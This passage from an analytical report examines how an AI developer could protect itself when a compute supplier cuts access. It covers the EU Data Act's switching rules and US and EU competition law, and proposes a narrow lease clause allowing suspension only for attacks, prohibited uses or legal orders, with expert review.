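The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers in the European Union to leave their cloud providers. Contracts may not require more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data out of their systems, but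 they may still charge for ending a fixed-term contract early.

The Act assumes that the customer wants to leave and the provider wants to keep it, which is not the problem Anthropic has with SpaceX. A customer whose provider gives notice gets its data back, but the Act does not require the provider to keep supplying chips or to find another supplier. The Act therefore reduces the part of R that comes from moving data and software, but not the wait for hardware.

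### Competition law and its limits

A customer might also argue that a supplier that cuts it off is abusing its market power. American law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, but in *Otter Tail Power* (1973) the Supreme Court ruled against an electricity company that refused to carry power for towns that wanted their own supply. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985) it ruled against a ski company that ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. In *Trinko* (2004), however, the court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer boundary of liability.

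European law is somewhat more generous. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company may have to share a facility if refusing would eliminate competition, the refusal has no objective justification, and the facility is indispensable. In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's top court ruled that a customer need not prove a platform is indispensable if the owner built it for other companies to use as well. A data centre built to rent out seems to fit that description, although the case concerned an app on a car's screen.

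All these arguments require the supplier to have market power. SpaceX has 3% of the cloud market by Synergy's estimate, so a customer would have to persuade a court that the relevant market is much narrower, such as large clusters of advanced chips available this year. The supplier can also argue that it needs the chips for its own models, which may well count as an objective justification. The remedy is also slow. The Android Auto ruling came more than six years after the customer first asked Google for access. A company with 90 days to find new chips could use such a claim in negotiations, but should not rely on it to secure capacity.

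Competition law has more influence before a dependency forms. When a cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer or takes over its supplier, the authorities can make continued access for rivals a condition of approving the deal. This creates a duty to supply while the buyer still wants the regulator's approval.

### Keeping a narrow power to withdraw

Suppliers should keep some power to cut access. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, according to Hindustan Times, that people could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons. A supplier that finds an attack running on its chips should be able to stop it without giving 90 days' notice. A provider that could never stop a forbidden training run would also be of little use in enforcing limits on AI development.

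Musk's stated right shows how not to write it. "Actions that harm humanity" has no definition, the judge would be a competitor, and the remedy is the return of the entire cluster, which the competitor could then use itself. Munster told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". A narrower clause would matter less in that way, because it would give the person running it fewer choices. For a large commercial lease, it might read:

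1. **Ordinary exit.** The Supplier may end the lease on 12 months' notice. If the Customer's replacement capacity is late, the Customer may stay for up to six more months at the market rent in the annex.
2. **Emergency suspension.** The Supplier may suspend access without notice only to stop an attack in progress, to stop a use on the list of prohibited uses, or to obey a legal order.
3. **Scope.** The Supplier will suspend only the jobs and accounts concerned, unless it can't otherwise stop the harm.
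4. **Review.** The Supplier will send its evidence to the agreed expert within 24 hours. The expert will decide within ten days whether the suspension may continue. If the expert doesn't confirm it by then, the Supplier will restore access.
5. **No gain.** The Customer pays no rent for suspended chips. Until the expert decides, the Supplier will neither use them nor rent them to anybody else.
6. **Data.** The Customer may retrieve its data and models throughout, except for material that the expert or a legal order tells the Supplier to withhold.
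7. **Legal orders.** The Supplier will give the Customer a copy of the order if the law allows it, and will restore access within two days of the order's end.

The fifth term is the main safeguard against suspensions on a pretext, because the supplier loses rent on the chips it suspends. On a lease of $3.1 billion a month, suspending 1% of the chips for ten days costs the supplier about $10 million, while suspending all of them costs it more than $1 billion. A supplier with evidence against a single account will therefore suspend just that account, and a supplier that only wants its chips back gains nothing by inventing an emergency.

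The same term could make an honest supplier hesitate to suspend access, since it pays for acting on a suspicion that may be wrong. The parties can reduce this risk by having the customer repay the lost rent if the expert confirms a prohibited use. The supplier then pays only for mistaken suspensions, which is tolerable at $10 million for a small one. If a suspicion covers the whole cluster, the parties may need the expert on call, with authority to decide within a day.
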